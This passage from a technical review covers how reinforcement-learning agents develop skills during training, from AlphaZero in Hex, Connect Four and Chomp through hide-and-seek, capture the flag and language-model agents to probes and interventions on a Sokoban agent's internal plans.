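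This complicates the division between a fast, intuitive network and a slow, deliberate search, because some of the search's apparent improvement comes from the network. The declining contribution of search depth also fits the lag in Hex, since an agent gains less from looking ahead once its policy already favours the moves a search would find.

The comparison with people is indirect because it relies on models of human play. Similar trends also do not show that people and AlphaZero learn in the same way. Zheng and colleagues present the results as a source of new hypotheses about human planning. One hypothesis would be that experienced players look further ahead because they consider fewer moves. Researchers could test it by checking whether the number of moves players consider falls before their planning depth rises.

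### What passes and failures can mean

At the end of training, the Hex agent still played pointless moves in about 25% of the tests for dead and captured cells. It may still recognise those cells. Its reward is the same for a quick win and a slow one, so once it is certain to win, it has no reason to avoid wasting a move. The maze agent's reward, by contrast, fell with every extra move.

Lovering and colleagues describe a position in which Black has three bridges that together guarantee a win. The network's value estimate was above 0.99 for every possible move, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. When the agent finished the game 100 times, it took more moves than necessary in 49. This is why they made the other tests forced. When they left out the defender's connections, the agent passed less often because it could take a longer route and still win. The probes also detected negative concepts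 less well than most others, so the agent may represent them poorly as well as have no reason to act on them.

A pass is also ambiguous, because the agent could answer White's move at A by recognising the bridge, by working out that White threatens to win, or by habitually filling the last gap in a chain. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might pass all their positive tests just by blocking an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain. Pass rates differed between concepts, which suggests that the pattern mattered, but the differences were small. Positions in which the usual reply to a bridge intrusion loses would be more informative, because an agent that relied on habit would fail them.

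Like the chess probes, the tests cover only concepts that people have already defined, in this case nine patterns from guides for human players.

### Checking every move with a solver

In a small enough game, researchers can compare the agent's moves with perfect play instead of choosing concepts. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) does this for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

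Kong and colleagues examined 60 games of self-play for each game setting, from three training runs. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the agents' moves matched the solver's best moves, but all 60 games contained mistakes, and the first mistake came at about the second move on average. On positions reached by random play, the agents matched the solver 33 times out of 56 (59%). In Chomp, the agents played perfectly in sample games on square boards but made a mistake on the first move of every game on the 9×10 and 10×11 boards.

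The Connect Four solver gives a higher score to a faster win, so some of the mistakes may be moves that win more slowly, which the agent has no reason to avoid, like the wasted moves in Hex. Others were real, because the sample game that Kong and colleagues plotted moved repeatedly between winning, drawn and losing positions.

The researchers then added the solver's best moves as an extra training target. On the 10×11 Chomp board, all 60 games became perfect, so the network could represent a perfect line of play that it had not learned from self-play. But the agents chose a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly reached positions on that board. In Connect Four, the match rate rose to 84.9%, but there were still no perfect games.

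A solver can find mistakes that no concept test covers, but it does not explain them. Kong and colleagues tested only the final checkpoints. Running the solver on earlier checkpoints would show whether the match rate rises gradually or in steps, without requiring researchers to choose the skills in advance. The method does not extend to full-sized chess or Go because no such solver exists for them.

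### Frequent positions and the order of learning

The frequency of positions might determine the order in which an agent learns, if concepts do not. For *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers and counted how often each position occurred. The counts followed *Zipf's law*, under which the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^α. The value of α was between about 0.8 and 1.0. At α = 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one.

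The pattern comes mainly from the rules. Every game starts from the same position and then branches, so early positions recur often and most later ones are rare. Neumann and Gros found similar curves in games played with random moves.

In Connect Four, the agents' value estimates were most accurate for the most frequent positions and became steadily worse for rarer ones. The pattern held when Neumann and Gros compared the estimates with the results of perfect play. This is surprising because the frequent positions are mostly early ones, which are the hardest to solve. The time a conventional solver needed fell exponentially from the most common positions to the rarest. How often the agents encountered a position thus seems to affect accuracy more than how hard the position is to solve. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) similarly reports, from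 a check of every legal position in a game, that AlphaZero's value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited during training.

Neumann and Gros say that agents learn positions in order from most to least frequent, but most of their evidence comes from comparing agents of different sizes, not successive checkpoints of one agent. It shows which positions a network of a given size evaluates well, and that the network learned those positions first is an inference. They borrowed the idea from a theory of language models in which a network learns separate skills one by one, starting with the most common. That theory predicts a sharp step between learned and unlearned skills, but the agents' error rose smoothly as positions became rarer. Neumann and Gros think this is because positions are not independent skills.

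Frequent practice also does not guarantee the right move. The empty board is the most common position in Connect Four, yet Kong and colleagues' agents often made a mistake on one of the first moves. The two studies used different agents and measured different things. A network can estimate the likely result of a game well and still rank similar opening moves incorrectly.

The effect of frequency also matters for the Hex tests, because their artificial boards may never occur in self-play. A fast policy could use a bridge correctly in common positions well before it passes tests on unusual ones. The tests may therefore date the policy's first use of a concept too late and overstate how far it lags behind the search, which can work out an unfamiliar position by trying moves.

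Neumann and Gros followed one of their Oware agents, the largest, through training. Its value estimates for late positions improved throughout. Its estimates for early positions improved at first, then stopped improving and eventually got worse. Oware players capture pieces until few remain, so many games end in the same small set of positions, which are among the most frequent. The agent did not simply learn common positions first and rare ones later.

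This forgetting may explain why the largest Oware agents played worse than smaller ones, because a mistake in the opening can decide the game, while a search can solve most nearly finished positions with little help from the network. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of a late position stays almost fixed during training because the result is already decided, but the value of an early position keeps changing as the players improve. The network may then forget what it learned about openings but retain its knowledge of endings. They have not confirmed this mechanism, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

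## Records of long training runs in multi-player games and language-model agents

In environments much larger than Hex or Connect Four, researchers mostly save checkpoints during one long run and describe how the agents' behaviour changes. These records can contain strategies that nobody would have thought to test for. But the opponents, the training data and sometimes the reward change at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change caused a new behaviour.

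### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and neither team earns rewards, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

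The agents learned by a policy-gradient method and never received a reward for touching a box or a ramp. Each agent acts through a fast policy with a memory of what it has seen. During training, the agents went through six strategies.

| Phase | What the agents do | Episodes before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
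| Ramp use | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the fort | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

Box surfing works because an agent can move itself while standing on a box, and a box it is holding moves with it. Baker and colleagues had not planned for this and had expected ramp defence to be the last phase, so they cannot have listed every phase in advance and then looked for matching behaviour.

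The researchers named the phases after watching the agents, and their curves come from three training runs. To support the division, they measured how far the agents moved each type of object and counted how many objects they locked. Some phases are obvious in these measurements, such as surf defence, when the hiders lock many more boxes during preparation. Box surfing causes only a slight rise in box movement, which would be easy to overlook without watching the games. The episode counts are approximate, since the paper also says the default agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence.

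These phases would have been hard to identify from the reward. One team's gain is the other's loss, so both teams can improve while the reward stays the same. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because one or two hiders often lack the time to lock every box.

The sequence of phases also depends on the training set-up. Fewer phases appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the environment less from game to game, and training with a quarter of the usual data per update never converged.

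For the hiders, the later phases mostly add to the earlier ones, since hiders that lock the ramps and boxes still build a fort. It is less clear whether the agents' general abilities grew too. Baker and colleagues took policies from each phase and trained them on separate tasks. Policies from later phases did better on navigation tasks, which require memory, but performance on tasks that involve arranging boxes was unrelated to the phase, even though the agents had arranged boxes over hundreds of millions of games.

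### How a learning opponent can start a new phase

Baker and colleagues explain the sequence as an *autocurriculum*, in which competing agents keep creating new tasks for each other. In the cheese maze, a given policy has the same expected reward throughout training, but in hide-and-seek a policy's expected reward also depends on what the other team currently does. Some invented figures for the seekers' average reward illustrate this.

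| | Hiders run away | Hiders build a fort |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Seekers fetch a ramp | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Fetching a ramp has an advantage of −0.2 for the seekers when the hiders only run, because it wastes time, and 1.1 when the hiders build a fort. If the hiders build a fort in a share p of games, the average advantage is 1.1p − 0.2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 0.15. More training makes the seekers more likely to fetch a ramp when p is above that point and less likely when it is below.

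In the maze, going to the cheese was the better policy from the first update, and the agent needed only enough experience to learn it. The seekers in this example, however, would never learn to fetch a ramp by playing against hiders that run. A learning opponent can therefore start a phase that would never begin in a fixed environment.

The hiders learned to counter ramps within about 10 million episodes, but the seekers needed another 270 million to counter locked ramps by surfing. The opponent's behaviour does not explain this delay, because the locked ramps and loose boxes that surfing requires were there for much of that time. Surfing takes several steps, and a seeker gains nothing from bringing a box to a locked ramp unless it then climbs up and rides the box to the fort. The delay looks more like the exploration problem of policy gradient methods, where an agent cannot learn from a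 success it never samples.

Researchers could test the explanation by freezing one team and continuing to train the other. Seekers should not learn to use ramps if the hiders are frozen before they learn to build forts. They should still learn box surfing if the hiders are frozen once they have learned to defend against ramps, because that defence already creates the need for it.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward was based only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it was based on everything the agents could observe. Competition led agents to use boxes without anyone specifying that boxes mattered. Because the comparison changed the reward as well as the opponents, it does not isolate the effect of an opponent that learns.

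### Changing behaviour behind a steady rise in skill

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a run in which 30 agents trained together on capture the flag in Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, and a player can tag an opponent to send them back to base. The maps vary from game to game, and each agent sees only the pixels on its own screen. Training lasted about 450,000 five-minute games.

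Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, so Jaderberg and colleagues also gave each agent an *internal reward*, which assigned a weight to each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. A slower evolutionary process adjusted these weights during training, and losing agents copied the policy and internal reward of better ones.

To find behaviours without listing them first, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second segments and described each segment by features such as which room the agent was in and the state of the flags. A program grouped similar segments into 32 clusters. The researchers still chose the features and the number of clusters, and they named the behaviours after seeing the clusters. Agents learned early on to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and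 then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report that agents playing Capture the Flag stopped following each other as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. The agents' skill rating did not show these large changes in behaviour. It rose steadily over the same run, passing that of average human players after about 100,000 games and that of strong players after about 180,000.

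Linear probes also showed the order in which the agents learned facts about the game. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five points in time, from the recent past to the near future. They then used the network's activations to predict the 200 answers. Facts about the agent's own base became predictable first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later.

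After 45,000 games, information about some situations was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron indicated, for example, whether the teammate was holding the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues counted such a neuron only if it predicted the situation with more than 97% accuracy. That standard is demanding for common situations but weak for rare ones, because always answering "no" is 98% accurate for something that happens 2% of the time. Like the chess probes, these results don't show that the network uses the information to choose its actions.

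Jaderberg and colleagues divided the record of the run into three phases. They based this division on a single population of 30 agents, which do not count as 30 independent runs because the agents played together and copied one another's weights. This copying could also change an agent's behaviour suddenly.

The internal reward changed during training, which makes the causes even harder to separate. Early on, it gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. The agents may have returned to defending their base because their opponents had become better at stealing flags, or because the penalty had increased. Separating these causes would require repeating the run with a fixed internal reward.

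Two professional games testers played against a pair of trained agents that were no longer learning. On one complicated map, the testers worked out and mapped the agents' usual routes, learned to avoid them, and could win consistently after six hours. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. The agents kept to their routes because their training had ended. During training, an opponent that exploited those routes would have pushed the agents to change them.

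### Entropy phases in language-model agents

Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that search the web, shop online or carry out tasks in simulated homes. Such an agent's policy gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The agent can write out reasoning before it acts, but training rewards the result of the task, so the written reasoning may not describe how the network chose its action.

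In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) tracked the entropy of language-model policies, meaning the spread of their choices, during training. They divided training into three phases: a fall in entropy, a sharp rise that they call an eruption, and a gradual decline. The last two phases then repeat. They based these divisions on entropy curves from runs with Qwen and Llama models, two training algorithms and three kinds of task. They say the pattern occurs often, but not always.

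In the first phase, the agent learns to write valid commands. A tool such as a search engine accepts requests only in an exact format, which the model has rarely or never seen. The share of valid attempts rises rapidly in the first steps of training and then levels off. Entropy falls because probability moves from many kinds of faulty command to the few that work. Li and colleagues found that this phase is shorter if the model has learned the format in earlier training.

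They attribute the eruption to interference between successful and failed attempts. In their algorithms, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its score relative to the group's average. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which changing the weights makes attempt i more probable. For a small update, the logarithm of the probability of attempt i changes in proportion to

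Σⱼ Aⱼ (gᵢ · gⱼ),

where Aⱼ is the advantage of attempt j and the dot product is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions.

Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +1 and a gradient of length 1, and a failed attempt has an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 2. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.2, the sum for the successful attempt is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and the update makes that attempt more probable. If the cosine is 0.8, the sum is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the update makes the successful attempt less probable, because reducing the probability of the failed attempt also reduces the probability of similar attempts.

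Li and colleagues found that successful and failed attempts overlap heavily in the network's activations, more so in agent tasks than in other language tasks. Once valid attempts are the most probable, lowering their probability spreads it over everything else, and entropy rises. The agent then repeats sentences more often and chooses product features that do not appear on the web page. The higher entropy also makes attempts less alike, which weakens the interference between successful and failed ones and lets the successful ones recover. As the policy concentrates on the successful attempts, attempts become similar again and entropy rises again.

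For a successful attempt to lose probability in the two-attempt example, the gradients must differ in length as well as overlap. Li and colleagues measured stronger interference from failed attempts just before an eruption than just after it. They also added a term to the training loss that pushes the activations of successful and failed attempts apart. Training became more stable, and a Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to 0% reached 79.69%. This intervention is better evidence for their explanation than the curves, although another method of stabilising training might have helped as much.

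These tasks have no opponent that learns. The cycles come from the agent itself, because each change in its policy changes the attempts it learns from next. The phases also differ in kind from those of hide-and-seek, because a rise in entropy means that the agent's choices have become more varied, but not necessarily that it has found a new strategy.

Language models trained to solve problems in a single answer behave differently. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their entropy easily collapses during basic reinforcement learning. It also describes two stages of training, which two research groups distinguished in 2025 after tracking how measurements changed over time. Answers first become shorter as the model quickly acquires basic skills, then longer as it slowly learns to link these skills into plans. Sudden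 improvements, often called "aha moments", occur when the model masters the words that introduce a plan.

Hu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the two stages. Early in training, the model mostly samples tokens it already favours, so those that earn a high reward quickly become more probable. If the best token starts with a low probability, the model rarely samples it, and its probability hardly changes. The model samples the best token often enough to learn it only after the familiar tokens offer little further gain. This resembles the bandit in which an agent seldom chose the rewarded action and so had almost no data to learn from.

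The survey's two stages concern skills and the length of answers, while the phases of Li and colleagues concern entropy, so the two stages are not equivalent to the first two phases. Both accounts begin with something the model can learn quickly, whether a command format or a basic skill.

### A language model learns to play Pac-Man

In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to play Pac-Man. In the main experiment, the model receives the maze as text and answers with a single token for up, down, left or right. It writes no reasoning, so it is a fast policy in the strict sense. An early version played from screenshots, and Wang and colleagues say that having to answer with one token forces this version to plan implicitly and makes its behaviour a black box.

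Wang and colleagues trained the agent on seven stages of increasing difficulty, from a 7×7 maze with one ghost and nine pellets to a 15×15 maze with four ghosts and 118 pellets. They defined these stages by maze size, ghosts and pellets, not by changes in the agent's behaviour. To measure progress, they had the agent play 12 games on each of eight mazes set aside for testing. It had three spare lives and had to eat every ordinary pellet within 512 moves.

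| Update | Games won on the hardest stage (of 96) | Training up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None on Pac-Man |
| 249 | 57 | Easier stages |
| 335 | 78 | Mainly the hardest stage since update 250 |

Most of the improvement therefore came before the hardest stage became the main training task. The sixth stage already had mazes of the same size and with the same number of pellets as the hardest stage, but only two ghosts. Training on the hardest stage also improved results on some easier ones. Wins on the fifth stage rose from 83 to 96 out of 96 without further practice on it.

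Progress was uneven. In one line of training, the agent won 77 of 96 games at update 270, 27 at update 305 and 61 at update 310. A score near 77 typically varies by about four games by chance, so the drop was real, but the three checkpoints in the table don't show it. Wang and colleagues also used these 96 games to choose which checkpoint to report, so the score of 78 is probably slightly too high. On a larger maze with 192 pellets, the checkpoints from updates 270 and 310 won none of their 96 games.

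The win rate in training would have made the agent look as if it had mastered the game when it had not, another case where the measurement creates an apparent phase. In the final stage of training, many games started from positions saved shortly before the agent had lost a life. The agent won all 192 games in one batch, but of the 132 restarted games on the hardest stage, 96 began with at most 15 pellets left, and 48 of those began with one. In the next batch, the agent won 114 of 120 restarted games on that stage but only 16 of the 36 that began normally.

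Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether failures came from perception, memory or decisions. In the text version, the program supplies the layout and a summary of where the agent has been. Lost games are therefore mainly evidence of poor decisions, although the model might still misread the text. They studied perception and memory in separate systems that play from screenshots, so those findings do not explain the scores in the table.

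The perception test required the model to copy a whole maze from a screenshot without an error. Training its vision component on mazes of several sizes instead of one raised the number of correct copies from 256 to 401 out of 531, and further training of its language component raised it to 427. In the decision test, a surrounding program proposed routes, the model picked one and the program carried it out. Giving the program better safety checks and making it commit more firmly to a chosen route raised the number of wins from 40 to 62 out of 64 on one map. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the program.

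The evidence about memory comes from a single case, in which the system misread Pac-Man's position by one square and recorded a wall as open floor. It read the next position correctly, but its memory still showed the wall as open floor. Wang and colleagues could not say how often this happens or whether it causes the system to lose games.

Another test covered 431 situations in which the system knew Pac-Man's position and the remaining pellets correctly. In 292 of them, its safety check still rejected every move it tested. Supplying the ghosts' true directions of travel reduced that number to 92, while supplying more precise positions made no difference. The system was missing information about motion, but the test used isolated situations and did not measure whether the correction would win more games.

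They therefore could not divide the lost games among the three causes. They also could not separate the effects of the staged training, the restarts and the reward, because they did not compare matched runs that differed in only one of these. Nor did they repeat runs with different random seeds to check whether the same recipe would give similar scores. Late in training, wins suddenly fell from 163 to 93 out of 192 between one batch and the next, and they could not determine the cause of this either. Every move in a game receives the same advantage, so a won game can reinforce its mistakes along with its good moves, which might make learning unstable. But the starting positions had also changed between the two batches, and harder positions could have lowered the score even if the policy had not become worse.

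## How planning forms inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have studied the network inside an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, whereas the Pac-Man experiments looked mainly at the agent's behavior. They can read the route along which the Sokoban agent is about to push a box, change that route by editing a few activations, and trace when some of the weights that determine it appeared in training.

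### The puzzle and the agent

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks the way. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the end.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC), the agent that later studies examined. Its main part is a stack of memory layers laid out like the board. In the usual version, each layer holds 32 numbers for every square. The layer updates a square's numbers using the current view of the level, the layer below, and its own previous numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares, forms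 a map of the board called a *channel*.

The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times per move, with each run called a *tick*. The agent therefore does nine layers of computation in sequence before every move, however hard the position is, which makes it a fast policy. It also keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue an earlier computation.

Guez and colleagues built no planning algorithm into the network, so any planning had to be learned during training. They trained the agent with a model-free policy-gradient method and a value function. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move.

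Researchers suspected early on that the agent plans. It rivals agents with built-in search, handles more boxes than it saw in training, and improves with extra time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.7% improvement in solve rate when the network receives the first view of a level ten times. It adds that in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the agent often paused for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed faster during the pauses.

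An agent that uses rules of thumb might benefit from extra time too, if its memory needs several ticks to fill with useful features. Researchers had to look at the Sokoban agent's memory to find out what it does with the extra time.

### Three conditions for planning

In reinforcement learning, planning usually means choosing actions by consulting an explicit model of the environment, as AlphaZero does with its search. That definition excludes model-free agents, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser one. Under it, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The definition allows any method of prediction.

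They tested these conditions on a DRC(3,3) agent that had trained for 250 million moves and solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. They guessed that it would plan in terms of individual squares, and defined two concepts:

| Concept | What it records for each square |
|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | The direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, or "never" |
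| Box push direction | The direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" |

In the AlphaZero study, a program could compute the chess concepts from the board. These two concepts depend on what this particular agent does later, so the researchers could determine their correct values only after the episode ended.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe takes only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square as input and predicts the concept for that square. Most squares are "never", and a probe could get high accuracy by always giving that answer, so Bush and colleagues used the *macro F1* score. For each of the five answers, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct and R is the share of true cases it correctly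 identifies. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five, so always answering "never" scores less than 0.2.

The baseline probes received the raw board instead of the agent's memory. Averaging the published scores for the five answers gives these results for the second layer:

| What the probe sees | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
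| Raw board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Agent's memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Agent's memory, 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The one-square baseline is very weak, because its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the probes on the agent's memory still score far higher. Giving a probe nine squares of the memory instead of one improves its score only a little, so the agent seems to store what will happen at each square in the memory for that square.

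The agent's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues tested for a list using probes that took a whole layer as input and predicted the action one to ten moves ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes.

The arrows mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues watched the paths grow from tick to tick, forward from the boxes, backward from the targets, and in several places at once. Some paths also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor that the box would then have blocked, but over the following ticks a longer route replaced this plan. In other levels, two paths led to the same target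 until one of them switched to another target.

These are selected examples from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they are the weakest part of the evidence. Bush and colleagues also measured the effect of extra time. They built levels with one box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. They held the agent still for zero to five steps before letting it play. Without extra steps, it solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, which were 2 squares long. It needed three extra steps to do the same with 14-square corridors. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew back from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path had reached the entrance.

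The agent needs more time for longer corridors, which it would not if it relied only on stored patterns that respond to the corridor's entrance. But this does not by itself show that the agent searches. Each update passes most information only to neighbouring squares, so any rule that uses the far end of the corridor has to wait for information from there to arrive.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses the information that the probes decode, researchers need a *causal intervention*, which changes the network's activations to see whether the agent's choice changes. They can erase some activations and check what the agent can no longer do, or write in new content and check whether the agent acts on it.

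Bush and colleagues edited the agent's activations by adding probe weights to them. Each probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each possible answer, and its score for that answer is the weighted sum w·g of the square's 32 activations, g. Replacing g with g + w always raises this score, because it adds w·w, which is positive. However, the edit changes the agent's behaviour only if the rest of the network uses the same information.

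Researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and one arrow to the start of the long route, and counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size.

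| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control is needed because an arbitrary disturbance can also drive the agent off the short path. The effect of this disturbance varied widely between random lists, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the walking levels. The trained probes worked reliably, and the decoded plan usually changed along with the route.

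Without the "never" marks, the interventions succeeded less often, especially in the walking levels, where much of the steering comes from closing the short path. A weak edit doesn't alter the plan, while a very strong one produces activations unlike any the network had in training, and the agent then stops responding sensibly.

In a third set of 200 levels, similar to those with the corridor, the edits made the agent play better. It solved none of these levels by default but most of them with extra time. When Bush and colleagues added an arrow for the agent's step into the corridor, or an arrow for pushing the nearby box out of the way, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. Adding the right arrow can therefore substitute for extra computation, which is hard to explain if the arrows are a by-product of a decision made elsewhere.

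### When the agent begins to use extra time

The agent trained for 250 million moves, and Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, since the correct answers depend on how that version of the agent plays. They also gave each checkpoint 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how many it solved only when given five extra steps at the start.

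Extra time helped the agent little at checkpoints where probes predicted its future moves poorly from its memory, and helped more as those predictions improved. Probe scores rose mostly early in training, though the fully trained agent still scored somewhat higher than the checkpoint at 50 million.

This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions because many things improve together early in training. The agent's early moves are also erratic and harder for any probe to predict, so the scores could rise partly because its play becomes more regular. Another comparison, which avoids some of this problem, measured how much the decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of the extra time. Bush and colleagues found that the checkpoints whose plans improved were also the ones that went on to solve more levels.

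*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the benefit of eight extra steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. A likely reason for the decline is that the agent learned to solve most medium levels without extra time, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the agent plans less.

### Path channels

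To learn how the network builds the arrows, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 study, which had trained for two billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers by hand and found that they could read the plan without probes, because many single channels already act as arrows. They call these *path channels*. For example, if the box-right channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

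| Group | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Box movement in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement in one direction | 10 |
| Movement in several directions combined | 29 |
| Next move only | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The first three groups contain the 59 path channels. Some are active up to about ten moves before the action, and others between ten and fifty moves before it. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and a short-term channel then takes over storing it.

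The labels are approximate. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reproduce each channel from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 66.4% for box-movement channels and 50.8% for agent-movement channels. Much of the correlation depends on the future moves, since it was below 20% for every channel when they used positions alone.

To check that the path channels hold the plan, researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current view. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The agent clearly relies on what the path channels store, but the 10.5%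 reduction is not negligible, and 21 of the non-path channels have no known function.

They then tried to make the agent choose a different next move, using 10,000 moments from its games.

| What the researchers edited | How often the agent made the chosen move |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
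| Activations chosen by a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Activations chosen by a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels sit just before the output. The 86.3% for the box-movement channels is more informative, because these channels hold routes that the network still has to turn into a move. The agent-movement channels scored low because they affect the choice only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

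Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes mix the path channels with others that only correlate with them, which would explain the lower scores in the last two rows. These scores are not comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who required the agent to complete a whole level by a particular route.

### How the network plans a route for one box

Suppose a box has to go to a target below and to the right of it, with no walls between them. Pushing it down and then right is as good as pushing it right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the agent's activations in a level like this.

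While the network computes its first move, filters that respond to boxes and targets activate a few path-channel squares next to each box and target. These squares are the ends of possible routes. At the box, the down and right channels are about equally active.

Next, *plan-extension kernels* lengthen these pieces. A kernel is a 3×3 block of weights that determines how activity at one square affects the squares around it on the next update. One type passes activity in the box-right channel one square to the right, which extends a route forward from the box. Another passes it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from the target. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can change direction. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

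Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative activity, which stops a route from growing through them. In the example, both routes soon connect the box to the target.

During the computation for the second move, the network settles on one of the two routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions reduce one another's activity until only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *winner-takes-all*. In an invented example, down starts at 0.50 and right at 0.40, and each loses 0.6 times the other's activity at every update. After one update they are at 0.26 and 0.10, and after two, down is at 0.20 and right has fallen below zero. The kernels then spread the result along both routes. In the real network, the weights slightly favour down over right, enough to break an exact tie. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions'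 channels, both routes stayed active.

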